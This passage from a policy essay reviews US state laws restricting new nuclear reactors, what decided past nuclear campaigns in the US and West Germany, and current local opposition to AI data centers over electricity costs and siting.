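| New Jersey | 1973 | A state finding that its waste disposal would be safe and meet federal standards | Repealed in 2026 |
| Rhode Island | 1974 | Approval by the legislature | In force |
| Vermont | 1975 | Approval by the legislature | In force |
| California | 1976 | A federally approved method of waste disposal | In force, with a study ordered |
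| Maine | After 1976 | A statewide vote and working waste disposal | In force |
| Hawaii | 1978 | A two-thirds vote in each house, under the state constitution | In force |
| Montana | 1978 | A statewide vote, findings on waste, safety systems and liability, and a bond for dismantling | Repealed in 2021 |
| Connecticut | 1979 | A federally approved method of waste disposal | Narrowed in 2022 and 2025 |
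| Oregon | 1980 | A licensed waste repository and a statewide vote | In force |
| Massachusetts | 1982 | A statewide vote and the legislature's findings on waste, emergency plans, cost and other matters | In force, with repeal under discussion |
| Wisconsin | 1983 | A waste facility, and a finding that the plant would benefit ratepayers financially | Repealed in 2016 |
| Kentucky | 1984 | Waste disposal ready when the plant needed it, at a known cost | Repealed in 2017 |
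| New York | 1986 | No condition; the Long Island Power Authority may not build a reactor in its service area | In force |
| Illinois | 1987 | A federally approved method of waste disposal, or approval by the legislature | Narrowed in 2023, repealed in 2026 |
| Minnesota | 1994 | No condition; the state bans new reactors outright | In force |
| West Virginia | 1996 | A waste facility with two years of operation, and a finding that ratepayers could afford the plant | Repealed in 2022 |

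Most of the conditions come from *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Lovell, 2006), a memo to Wisconsin legislators. Most of the current positions come from *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, a page by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group. The institute describes Minnesota's ban as waiting for a federal waste site, but the statute sets no such condition.

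Sources count these laws differently because the laws vary. The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) counts 16, including New York's narrow ban. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance counts 14 but does not list them all, so it is unclear which two it leaves out, though New York is probably one. Lovell's memo covers 20 states because it includes four whose laws dealt with rates or the choice of plant. Kansas, for instance, told regulators to presume that a utility had been imprudent if it built an unneeded reactor while there was no approved way to dispose of the waste. The Nuclear Energy Institute is inconsistent about New Jersey. Its list of repeals includes the state, but another of its pages, *Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums*, describes New Jersey's restriction as only partly lifted, presumably because developers there must still show how they will store their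 waste.

### Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia

In 2009 the nuclear industry tried to overturn restrictions in six states and failed in all six, according to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*, which reprints a statement by an anti-nuclear group. Defenders of the laws cited both cost and waste. The federal government had just frozen its plan for a permanent waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and critics in Wisconsin put the price of one reactor at $6 billion to $12 billion. The Minnesota House voted 70 to 62 to keep the state's ban.

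Four of those six states have since repealed their laws. Wisconsin was first, in 2016. According to Kaufman's *States are lifting bans on nuclear power*, legislators there presented repeal as a way to supply reliable, clean power to manufacturers whose shareholders wanted lower carbon emissions. Kentucky followed in 2017, in the hope that reactors could reuse the transmission lines and other equipment of its coal plants. Montana, which had not been among the six, repealed its law in 2021, and West Virginia did so in 2022.

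Congress withdrew the money for Yucca Mountain in 2011, and the country still has no permanent site for nuclear waste. State legislators dropped the waste condition anyway. They had a reasonable case, since utilities had by then stored used fuel at their plants for decades. But anyone who had relied on the condition to keep reactors out found that it lasted only as long as legislators cared about waste.

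Wisconsin and West Virginia, the two states that made a reactor's cost to ratepayers a separate condition, also repealed their laws. Montana's voter-approved law was the closest any state came to California's failed Proposition 15. It required effective safety systems, full compensation for accident victims and a bond of at least 30 percent of the plant's cost to pay for dismantling it. The legislature removed the safety conditions, which might not have survived a challenge in federal court anyway.

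### Affordability as a reason for repeal

In August 2023 Illinois Governor J. B. Pritzker, a Democrat, vetoed a bill to lift his state's ban on large reactors. He said the reactors were so costly that they would cause "exorbitant ratepayer-funded bailouts", according to Nuclear News' *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026). Later that year he signed a bill allowing reactors of up to 300 megawatts. In January 2026 he lifted the rest of the ban by signing the Clean and Reliable Grid Affordability Act, which he said would lower prices. The act passed 37 to 22 in the Senate and 70 to 37 in the House, but these votes are a poor measure of support for reactors because it also covered battery storage, energy efficiency and help for low-income households.

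New Jersey's repeal came in April. Its 1973 law had required an approved method of waste disposal that did not exist, and the new law lets the state accept safe storage that meets federal rules. Governor Mikie Sherrill, also a Democrat, defended the repeal by saying, "For costs to come down, we need more energy supply" (Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026)). The act attributes high bills to record capacity prices, which the regional grid pays power plants for promising to be available, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* (2026). In July Sherrill signed a second act, under which the state will seek at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear capacity (World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026)).

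In the 1970s and 1980s, high bills were an argument against new plants because customers were paying for plants they did not need. In the 2020s, demand was growing faster than supply and the shortage raised prices, so a politician who wanted lower bills could ask for more plants, as Missouri's legislators did in 2025.

Illinois customers had also benefited recently from existing reactors. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) reports that the legislature had twice rescued plants with subsidies, which later turned into credits on electricity bills. But customers had paid for most of those plants' construction long ago, while the cost of a new reactor still has to be recovered. If its power costs more than the market price, customers or taxpayers will probably make up the difference, which is roughly what Pritzker had warned about in 2023.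 Illinois expects construction of its new reactors to begin by 2033, so they cannot lower anyone's bills this decade. Repeal may still benefit customers, but nobody can know until a state has built a plant and paid for it.

Some New York politicians, including the legislators who oppose Governor Kathy Hochul's subsidies for new plants, draw the opposite conclusion from high bills. Hochul has raised the state's target for new nuclear power from 1 gigawatt to 5. In April 2026 Kevin Parker, the Democrat who chairs the Senate's energy committee, was planning legislation to halt nuclear projects for two years.

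### California's study and the other surviving bans

In February 2026 California legislators introduced AB 2647, a bill to exempt reactors whose designs the NRC had licensed since 2005 from the state's 1976 ban. Sierra Club California, the Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups opposed it, according to the Davis Vanguard (2026). In April its sponsors replaced the exemption with a study. The legislature passed that version, which leaves the ban unchanged, in August. *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry* (Governor of California, 2026) announced his signature on September 30.

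As the bill stood in June, the state's energy commission had until July 2027 to complete the study, which would assess in part whether new reactors could meet California's needs cost-effectively, including what ratepayers and taxpayers would pay to manage used fuel. Opponents, including the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, repeated the Supreme Court's 1983 point that nobody could yet estimate the cost of waste disposal, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026). The committee agreed that the deadline was probably too short.

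Lisa Calderon, the Democrat who wrote the bill, cited both affordable electricity and the climate. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) gives more weight to the climate, since the state has promised to get all its electricity from clean sources by 2045. Affordability is a harder argument to make in California, where a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours in June paid $347, compared with $183 nationally. Critics say billion-dollar reactors would raise bills further. Several of them would still keep Diablo Canyon open, because power from an old plant is relatively cheap.

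Other states have also ordered studies before deciding. Hawaii's study concluded in December 2025 that the state should keep its restriction. In 2026 Minnesota approved money for a study, according to Construction Owners' *States Accelerate Nuclear Planning as Power Demand Reshapes Energy Strategy* (2026). All six New England governors said in March they wanted to explore advanced reactors, although four of their states still restrict construction. Moritz (2026), in *New England not likely to see nuclear power revival any time soon*, thought the obstacles remained large.

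### Which laws survived

Laws that required a vote seem to have survived better than laws that relied on officials' findings. Seven states required a vote by the public or the legislature before anyone could build a reactor: Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. Six of those laws stand. Another seven states relied mainly on officials' findings, usually about waste, and only California's law is intact. This grouping is debatable, because California's legislature can reject the finding and the Illinois legislature could have approved a reactor without one.

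Rhode Island's and Vermont's laws may also have survived partly because they are less of an obstacle. A legislature that has to approve each reactor can vote for the plant it wants without repealing the requirement. A state whose law makes new reactors wait for a federal waste site cannot meet that condition itself, so it has to change the law to allow a new plant.

Party control fits the record about as well. Republicans held the governor's office and both legislative chambers in Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia when those states repealed their laws. Since 2016, they have not held all three at once in any of the nine states whose restrictions stand. Montana's requirement for a public vote did not stop a Republican legislature from repealing its law.

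Illinois and New Jersey don't fit this pattern, because Democrats controlled both. Democratic voters had become more supportive of nuclear energy by then, with 46 percent in favor in a 2025 Gallup poll, up from 34 percent in 2016. Electricity prices may also help explain the change. Both states belong to PJM, a regional power market where demand has grown faster than supply, and none of the nine states that still have restrictions does. But both also had working reactors and a trained workforce, and the political scientist Barry Rabe told Tomich that federal money for nuclear power probably attracted Democratic governors too.

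Rising electricity demand can't explain the repeals in Wisconsin and Kentucky, because electricity use was flat at the time. Climate policy helps explain the changes there and in California, but Massachusetts and Oregon also have climate goals and have kept their bans.

Sixteen states and six repeals are too few to separate these explanations, especially because states with similar laws also tend to have similar politics. The cases are not independent either, since the same industry lobbied in many states at once and legislators copied one another. The record also changes quickly. According to the Gateway for Accelerated Innovation in Nuclear's *2024-25 State Activities in Nuclear Overview* (2025), seven states considered loosening their restrictions in 2025 and only Connecticut's change became law that year. Illinois and New Jersey followed within four months.

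Massachusetts may be next. *Power moves and penny pinches* (Healy, 2026) reported on November 30 that legislators there were considering lifting the ban as households faced rising costs. They have until January 5 to agree on a broad energy affordability bill (Canary Media, *Time is running out for Massachusetts’ big energy affordability bill*). Massachusetts requires a public vote on any new reactor, and it is outside PJM. If it repeals its law, that will weaken the case for either of those explanations.

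## What decided the outcomes in the nuclear cases

The American cases differ in which argument was most prominent, who had the power to decide, and how much of what opponents won is still in place.

| Case | Leading argument | Who decided | What opponents won | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri, 1976 | Cost | Voters | A ban on charging customers for unfinished plants | In force, with an exception for gas plants since 2025 |
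| Washington State, 1981 | Cost | Voters | A public vote before agencies borrow for a large plant | In force, but hardly used |
| After Three Mile Island, 1979–80 | Safety | The NRC and the president | Emergency planning, better instruments and training | In force for large reactors, though the NRC has proposed smaller planning zones |
| Seabrook | Cost, then siting | State legislature, then the NRC | A ban on charging customers for unfinished plants, and the end of one of two reactors | Ban in force, other reactor running |
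| Shoreham | Siting and cost | County and state governments | The closure of a finished plant | Plant gone; the Long Island Power Authority still may not build a reactor in its area |
| Diablo Canyon, 1988 | Cost | State utility commission | A safety committee that can only advise | Committee now in state law, plant running |
| California's waste law, 1976 | Safety in the failed initiative, cost in the law | Legislature, then the Supreme Court | A halt to new reactors | In force, with a study ordered |
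| Vermont Yankee, 2005–13 | Safety, officially cost | Legislature, then a federal appeals court | Two laws that the court largely struck down | Plant closed in 2014 for economic reasons |

In every case except Three Mile Island, opponents got their result from voters or from a state or local government. The NRC licensed Seabrook, Shoreham and Diablo Canyon and renewed Vermont Yankee's license. The campaigns in Missouri, Washington and New Hampshire produced laws that protected customers, but a reactor kept running in each state. The rules that followed Three Mile Island made reactors safer but did not limit what customers paid. Diablo Canyon is the only case in which a dispute about rates produced a body to review a reactor's safety.

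### The economic explanation

The campaigns in the table are a poor sample because they are the ones people remember. *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) counts 134 reactors that American utilities cancelled between 1970 and 1989, after spending more than $15 billion on them. The campaigns in the table involved only a handful of these. Utilities probably dropped most of the others for nationwide reasons, chiefly slow growth in demand and the high cost of borrowing.

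Utilities had also become less able to pay for construction themselves. They generated 42 percent of their investment capital internally in 1965 but less than 25 percent in 1972. A study that Delmas and Heiman cite found that a company's share price tended to rise when it cancelled a reactor. Investors evidently thought that many of the plants were not worth finishing.

The timing also supports this explanation. Utilities ordered 231 reactors through 1974, only 15 after that, and none after 1977. Orders stopped before Three Mile Island and before most of the lawsuits against the NRC, which rose from 15 in 1975 to 83 in 1982, counting pending cases. Protest may have helped end projects that utilities had already started, but most of it came too late to explain why they stopped ordering new reactors.

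Some scholars have doubted that protest caused the decline at all. Elizabeth Nichols argued in 1987 that utilities gave up reactors mainly for economic reasons, and the sociologist James Jasper also had doubts, according to Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*. But Jasper did not think economics explained everything. In *Nuclear Politics* (1990), he asked why the United States, France and Sweden had similar nuclear policies at the time of the 1973–74 oil crisis and very different ones later, and he gave weight to political culture and to the individuals in charge. The sociologist John Campbell blamed the industry's failure to standardize its reactors and the AEC's failure to produce a workable safety policy. He traced the collapse to a conflict between the ways that markets and democracies make decisions.

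A simpler economic argument is that Americans had cheaper alternatives to nuclear power. Nivola (2004), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Energy in the United States*, disputed the common view that a fearful public and hostile regulators had ruined nuclear power. American utilities, unlike those in France and Japan, had plenty of coal, natural gas and hydroelectric power. Kolb's study of 18 countries gives this argument only weak support. He found no significant link between how much a country depended on imported energy and how much of its nuclear program it completed. But dependence on imports is a crude measure of what a utility would have paid for coal.

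### How far opponents raised the costs

Blaming costs leaves open why reactors became so expensive. NRRI (1980), a research institute for state utility regulators, estimated that reactor costs had risen nearly 18 percent a year over the previous decade, enough to multiply a plant's price by five. General inflation accounts for part of this, and coal plants became more expensive too. But a Harvard and MIT study described in Multinational Monitor (1986) found that nuclear costs rose two to three times as fast as coal costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Both kinds of plant faced similar wages and interest rates, so something particular to reactors was raising their cost.

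Charles Komanoff, an energy consultant, thought safety regulation was largely responsible for the rising cost of nuclear plants. His 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation* used the costs of completed plants rather than the industry's estimates. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Komanoff counted 21 federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. Kolb, citing Komanoff's book, reports that stricter requirements doubled the materials, equipment and labor needed for each unit of capacity and tripled the engineering work.

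Pielke also cites a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus that compared reactors finished before Three Mile Island with those under construction at the time that opened later. The later group had a median cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. These costs exclude interest, so high interest rates do not explain the difference. Plants had to be partly redesigned and rebuilt as the rules changed.

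Regulators can also write rules because of an accident or their own research, so we need evidence that opponents caused some of this. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, tested this statistically on plants licensed between 1967 and 1978. She concluded that public participation had a major effect on licensing and on what the plants cost, and she attributed this to regulators' inability to settle certain issues. Opponents could presumably raise the same unsettled issue against one plant after another.

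*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in places with more pro-environmental attitudes and policies. This is what one would expect if local opposition made reactors more expensive, but the evidence is only suggestive because the sample was small and the study had no direct measure of opposition.

Delmas and Heiman compared the United States with France, where protests were at least as vehement but the state cancelled only two reactors. American opponents could challenge a plant in licensing hearings, in the courts, before a utility commission or at the ballot box, while the French public had only an early hearing on the site. Between 1954 and 1979, the average time from ordering a reactor to running it rose from just over three years to almost 13 in the United States, and from two years to six in France.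 A 1995 chapter by Linda Cohen, Mathew McCubbins and Frances Rosenbluth made a similar comparison between the United States and Japan, and *Site Fights* cites it for the view that closed hearings and procedures help explain how Japan could build so much.

But France also had a single state-owned utility that built its reactors and settled on one type in 1975, while American utilities bought from four manufacturers and about a dozen engineering firms. The American process was also slowing before the protests. The time it took rose from 86 months in 1966 to 122 in 1970, and Delmas and Heiman themselves date the activist period from 1971. Montgomery and Quirk, in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, link the cost increases before 1970 to bottlenecks.

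Delay by itself also explains less than opponents and utilities both tended to claim. Interest during construction grew from under 10 percent of an American plant's cost in 1973 to 30 percent in 1992. Suppose a plant costs $100, of which $10 is interest. If interest grows to 30 percent of the total and nothing else changes, the other $90 has to be 70 percent of the new total, which is therefore

$90 ÷ 0.70 ≈ $129.

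Longer construction and higher interest rates together would have added about 29 percent. The 2016 study found that the other costs nearly tripled.

The utilities caused some of that increase themselves, as at Shoreham and Diablo Canyon. Komanoff (1985) thought that total losses on the reactors finished, cancelled or still unfinished after 1982 might reach $100 billion, and blamed the industry and the government for years of unrealistic cost estimates. The causes of the increase are still disputed. In *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of not wanting to reform regulation and therefore denying that it raised costs.

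The economic and political explanations are more compatible than their proponents sometimes suggest, because delay helped opponents when demand was falling. If a utility finished a reactor quickly, customers were already paying for it by the time anyone noticed that the demand forecast was wrong. If a lawsuit or hearing delayed the reactor for three years, the utility could discover the error while it could still cancel. Kolb thinks this happened in West Germany, where delays led to cancellations because demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than forecasters had expected. Delay would have much less effect when demand is rising, since the utility would still want the plant.

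Safety and cost arguments were also connected in practice, whichever one campaigners emphasized. Some of the expense that consumer groups complained about came from rules that safety campaigners had demanded. A safety rule could therefore strengthen a campaign's cost argument even if the campaign had never mentioned the rule to ratepayers.

### Cost and danger in the news

In a 1989 article, the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied how American television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns had presented nuclear power since 1945. They sorted the arguments into what they called packages, each made up of a central idea and the images and catchphrases that usually go with it. The packages that favored nuclear power were about progress and energy independence. The critical ones presented it as a runaway technology, an unaccountable business,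 a worse choice than conservation and solar power, or a bad investment. Another package treated it as a devil's bargain, with real benefits but terrible harm later.

Their scheme separates cost from danger, so it can distinguish critics who fear reactors from those who only think they waste money. Campaigners often used both arguments. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, opposition groups argued that nuclear power was a runaway technology and that reactors were not cost-effective. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whom Kolb quotes, found that press coverage became steadily more negative after the mid-1960s. They concluded that the movement had persuaded journalists to associate nuclear power with debt as well as death. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis that applied a similar method to 34 years of the opponents' own rhetoric, found that their arguments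 reinforced one another.

Cost was less prominent after an accident. Big Think lists accountability, runaway technology and scientific uncertainty as the themes that Chernobyl strengthened. Yet New York's law on taking over LILCO, passed soon after Chernobyl, rested on cost, which was the argument state legislators could most safely write into a law, though not the one that got the most attention from journalists.

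News coverage also depends on somebody objecting. Wisconsin repealed its restriction on new reactors in 2016 with little press attention, according to *No conflict, no coverage* (2018). The paper drew on interviews with public relations staff in politics and the nuclear industry, who had made a concerted effort to control how the public saw the repeal. The law, which campaigners had won in the 1980s, was easier to remove once few of them were still paying attention.

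### West Germany

West German opponents made safety their main argument, and they did not have to present it as an economic objection. In 1972 the country's highest administrative court ruled that safety took precedence over promoting nuclear power. In 1976 parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act to require every necessary precaution in light of current science and technology. The wording was vague enough that judges had to decide for themselves whether a reactor was safe enough. American state courts and legislatures could not have decided that question, because federal law reserved it for the NRC.

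Large protests began in early 1975 at Wyhl, in the southwest. A few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor, and after police removed them, several thousand came back and stayed for most of the year. In 1976 and 1977, much larger and often violent demonstrations at Brokdorf and elsewhere made nuclear power a national issue and split the governing Social Democrats and Free Democrats. Courts ordered work to stop at four plants in 1977. The federal and state governments then agreed that nobody could get a license for a new reactor without a practical plan for its waste. The authorities issued no construction licenses between July 1977 and July 1982.

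Lawsuits permanently stopped only one German plant, Mülheim-Kärlich, which ran briefly before courts invalidated its permit. They had a larger effect on cost. Kolb cites a 1981 estimate that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without the court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements. The German movement made reactors uneconomic without campaigning mainly about electricity bills.

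The German movement also kept its safety demand, because the Green Party, which grew partly out of the movement, took it up. Kolb partly credits the party's entry into government for the decision to end nuclear power, which became law in 2002. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the reactors by an average of 12 years, according to *Atomkraft Nein Danke*, a student thesis on German policy. Merkel reversed her decision a few months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Germany closed eight reactors permanently and promised to close all 17 by 2022, according to Takao. An energy shortage delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

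Germany therefore shows that a movement that argues mainly about safety can win a lasting national law. Winning it took almost three decades of campaigning, and the law probably would not have lasted without an accident abroad, much as the American safety rules of 1980 had depended on an accident in the United States.

Researchers have tried to explain why the outcomes in Germany and the United States differed. In 1986 the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the two countries with France and Sweden, looking at how easily challengers could get a hearing and how well each government could carry out its decisions. Joppke (1993), in *Mobilizing against nuclear energy*, compared Germany and the United States in more detail and also considered political culture, timing and the movements' own organizations. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (2024) notes that the United States, West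 Germany and France all had considerable anti-nuclear litigation, so the number of lawsuits does not explain the difference. According to Kolb, French courts mostly considered whether officials had followed the right procedure, while German courts could consider the safety of the reactor.

Germany's electoral system probably influenced its nuclear policy more than a national aversion to risk did, because proportional representation let a small party threaten the large ones. Riester and Verclas (2012) mention that some analysts attribute the policy to risk aversion, but polls from the period do not support this. Between 1978 and 1984, supporters of nuclear power outnumbered opponents by about four points in Germany, while American opinion was almost evenly divided.

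Kolb's own test covered 18 wealthy democracies up to 1986. For each country, he calculated the share of planned, unfinished and operating reactors that it shut down or failed to complete. He then measured how closely this share correlated with eight possible causes, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Possible cause | All 18 countries | 14 countries that were already building reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among political leaders | 0.63 | 0.59 |
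| Anti-nuclear public opinion | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Strength of the movement | 0.34 (not significant) | 0.37 (not significant) |
| Openness of political institutions | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.51 |

The share was 40 percent in the United States and 34 percent in West Germany, so a movement that used every argument and one that relied mainly on safety had similar results by this measure. It was zero in France, where the movement was as strong as in West Germany but political leaders were united. It was 100 percent in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where opponents only had to stop their governments from starting.

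Kolb's measure counts every unbuilt reactor, including those that a utility dropped because it no longer needed the power. This is a serious weakness, and it makes the American figure particularly hard to interpret. His results are better evidence that protest alone was not enough than that protest caused any particular cancellation.

### The best cases on each side

Shoreham is the strongest evidence that combining safety and cost arguments helped. The county's refusal to plan an evacuation kept the finished plant idle until LILCO was desperate for money, and the state could then offer the company higher electricity rates in return for closing it. Either the refusal or the rate offer alone would probably not have been enough.

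Seabrook fits this view least well, because opponents there also combined evacuation and cost arguments, yet the reactor opened. One likely reason is that the state ban they had won on cost would have prevented New Hampshire from offering PSNH a rate increase to abandon the reactor, as New York did with LILCO. Federal officials had also changed the emergency-planning rules by then, but those changes applied to Shoreham too.

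Seabrook is also the strongest evidence that mixing cost and safety arguments weakened the safety demand. The Clamshell Alliance wanted to end nuclear power, but the governor it helped elect in 1978 supported the plant. The alliance had little basis for demanding that he oppose it, since he had campaigned on banning construction charges and had kept that promise.

California's Proposition 15 is the best evidence that a campaign loses little by dropping a demand that has no chance of success. It kept the safety demand intact in 1976 and lost by two to one, while the legislature's narrower law still blocks new reactors 50 years later. The accident at Three Mile Island did not win enough support for such measures either, as Missouri's vote on nuclear waste in 1980 showed.

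Both ballot measures could have shut down plants that utilities had already built or were building, and voters may have objected to that more than to the safety requirements themselves. The Diablo Canyon settlement and the NRC's post-accident rules both let reactors keep running if their owners complied. Campaigns often included both people who wanted stricter safety rules and people who wanted no reactors, but stricter rules were much easier to win.

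## Campaigns against AI data centers

Companies train and run AI systems in data centers. A typical one built for AI uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Meta's planned Hyperion data center would need 5 gigawatts, more than four reactors like Seabrook's could supply. Opponents mostly use the cost and siting arguments, and in 2026 they won nearly every local vote on data centers.

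### How a data center changes other customers' bills

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year for power plants and wires and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A data center asks for another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The table shows the new price per kilowatt-hour if all customers pay the same rate, leaving out fuel.

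| Yearly cost of new equipment | The data center opens | It never opens |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 9.2 cents | 11 cents |
| $300 million | 10.8 cents | 13 cents |

If the new equipment costs less than $200 million a year, the data center helps pay for the existing system and everyone's price falls. If it costs more, other customers pay for equipment that the data center needed. The last column shows the problem utilities had in the 1970s, when they built reactors for demand that never came.

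Regulators can try to make a data center pay for its own equipment, but this is difficult. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a review partly funded by Google's charitable arm, summarizes a critical report on how utilities shift the cost to other customers. A utility can classify a new power line as an improvement for the whole system and spread the expense among all its customers. It also earns a return on its rate base, which gives it a reason to build more. Many data centers buy power under confidential contracts, so consumer advocates often cannot check whether the price covers the cost.

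A large new customer can also raise the price of everyone's electricity through wholesale markets, where the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price that every plant receives. Some of these markets set capacity prices by auction, and those prices rise when supply is tight.

### Estimates of the effect

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, a regional electricity market whose 13 states include Virginia and New Jersey. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and forecast data centers accounted for 9 percent of the wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour, Utility Dive reported. If all of that reached a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, it would add about $10 to its monthly bill. The figure covers only capacity payments, not any effect on the price of the electricity itself or on transmission charges.

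Data centers added $29.4 billion to the cost of PJM's last four capacity auctions, 46 percent of the total, according to BTW Media. Much of this was for data centers that had not been built. In the December 2025 auction, they accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that PJM's market monitor attributed to data centers, according to Utility Dive. Customers were paying early for demand that might not appear, much as ratepayers in the 1970s paid for unfinished reactors. E3, an energy consulting firm, blames data centers less. It attributed about half of one large jump in PJM's capacity price to growth in all demand, and the rest to plant retirements, changes in market rules and other causes.

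*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 announced projects, a total of 38.9 gigawatts, by 2030. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the peak season, or about $16 a month for the same household. Higher wholesale prices would cause 68 percent of the increase, and transmission charges the rest. Allowing new gas plants next to the data centers would cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Developers will probably not build everything they announce, but in the model a quarter of the projects produced about 60 percent of the wholesale increase.

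Other studies find little effect or even a benefit. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* describes a University of Southern California study of local wholesale prices. The first data center at a point on the grid raised the congestion part of the price by $2.30 per megawatt-hour over the following year, less than a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour. E3 found no evidence that Virginia, the world's largest data center market, had shifted costs from data centers to households in the past.

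*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that a 10 percent increase in data center capacity cut household electricity rates by about 0.4 percent. For the average customer, this meant that data centers built from 2019 to 2024 had lowered rates by about 6 percent. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. Developers may prefer states where they expect power to stay cheap, and this alone would make data centers look harmless. The researchers therefore predicted each state's data center growth from the miles of highway it had in the 1947 interstate plan, which today's electricity prices could not have influenced. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor, though they used a statistical test designed for weak predictors.

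These results can all be right, because the reassuring ones mostly describe years when the grid had spare capacity. Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024. PJM's capacity price then rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024 to $329 for 2026. Watten and colleagues warn that limits on supply could reverse their result. If utilities instead build enough new plants and lines, campaigners could lose the cost argument even as the number of data centers keeps growing.

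### Who objects

About 70 percent of Americans oppose having a data center near them, according to a 2026 poll that Watten and colleagues cite. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) cites another poll that put opposition at 59 percent. The higher figure is close to the share who said after Chernobyl that they would oppose a local nuclear plant.

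The number of active opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). The groups have spread to 49 states, and Republican and Democratic legislators have both proposed restrictions. President Trump has blamed the opposition on Chinese influence, but experts told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that this was an exaggeration.

Electricity bills are a common complaint. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune, said of the cost of grid improvements, "It doesn't go to the developer." TechRadar's list of other reasons for opposition includes strained water systems, noise, air pollution and doubtful economic promises. Most of these are versions of the siting argument. Some residents also resent the secrecy of projects in which developers have asked local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements.

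TechRadar's list does not include a catastrophe caused by AI. Some protesters, including people who rallied outside New York's City Hall in October, object to the technology as well as the buildings. But a resident who worries about a well running dry has no particular reason to care what the computers are for, and would probably be satisfied if the developer moved to the next county.

### Counting the projects

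The most widely quoted count comes from Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition had "blocked or delayed" at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figure was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). TechRadar gives $156 billion for all of 2025.

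These totals combine cancelled projects with postponed ones, which developers may still build. The values are planned spending, which a developer can announce long before raising the money. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so most readers cannot check whether local opposition caused a particular delay. A project may also have trouble getting grid connections or financing, as many reactors did in the 1970s.

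A narrower count gives much smaller numbers. According to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026), the climate company Relae found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted that quarter at $64 billion.

The industry is still growing quickly. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described the cancellations and moratoria as real but "not the whole story". TechRadar reports that developers are also suing to overturn local decisions and have had some early victories.

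### What a moratorium stops

Under a local moratorium, a town or county usually stops approving new data centers for a fixed time while it writes rules on land use, noise and water. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) gives several examples. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause although no developer had proposed anything there. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring city. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month pause, and Independence County, Arkansas, paused approvals through 2031 because of its limited water supply. One Kentucky county has banned new data centers permanently.

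In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause in certain environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the order has no fixed deadline and runs until a state agency finishes an environmental study, though Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) describes it as lasting up to a year. Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education are exempt. Hochul can presumably end the pause by signing another order, so it is easier to remove than California's 1976 law on new reactors.

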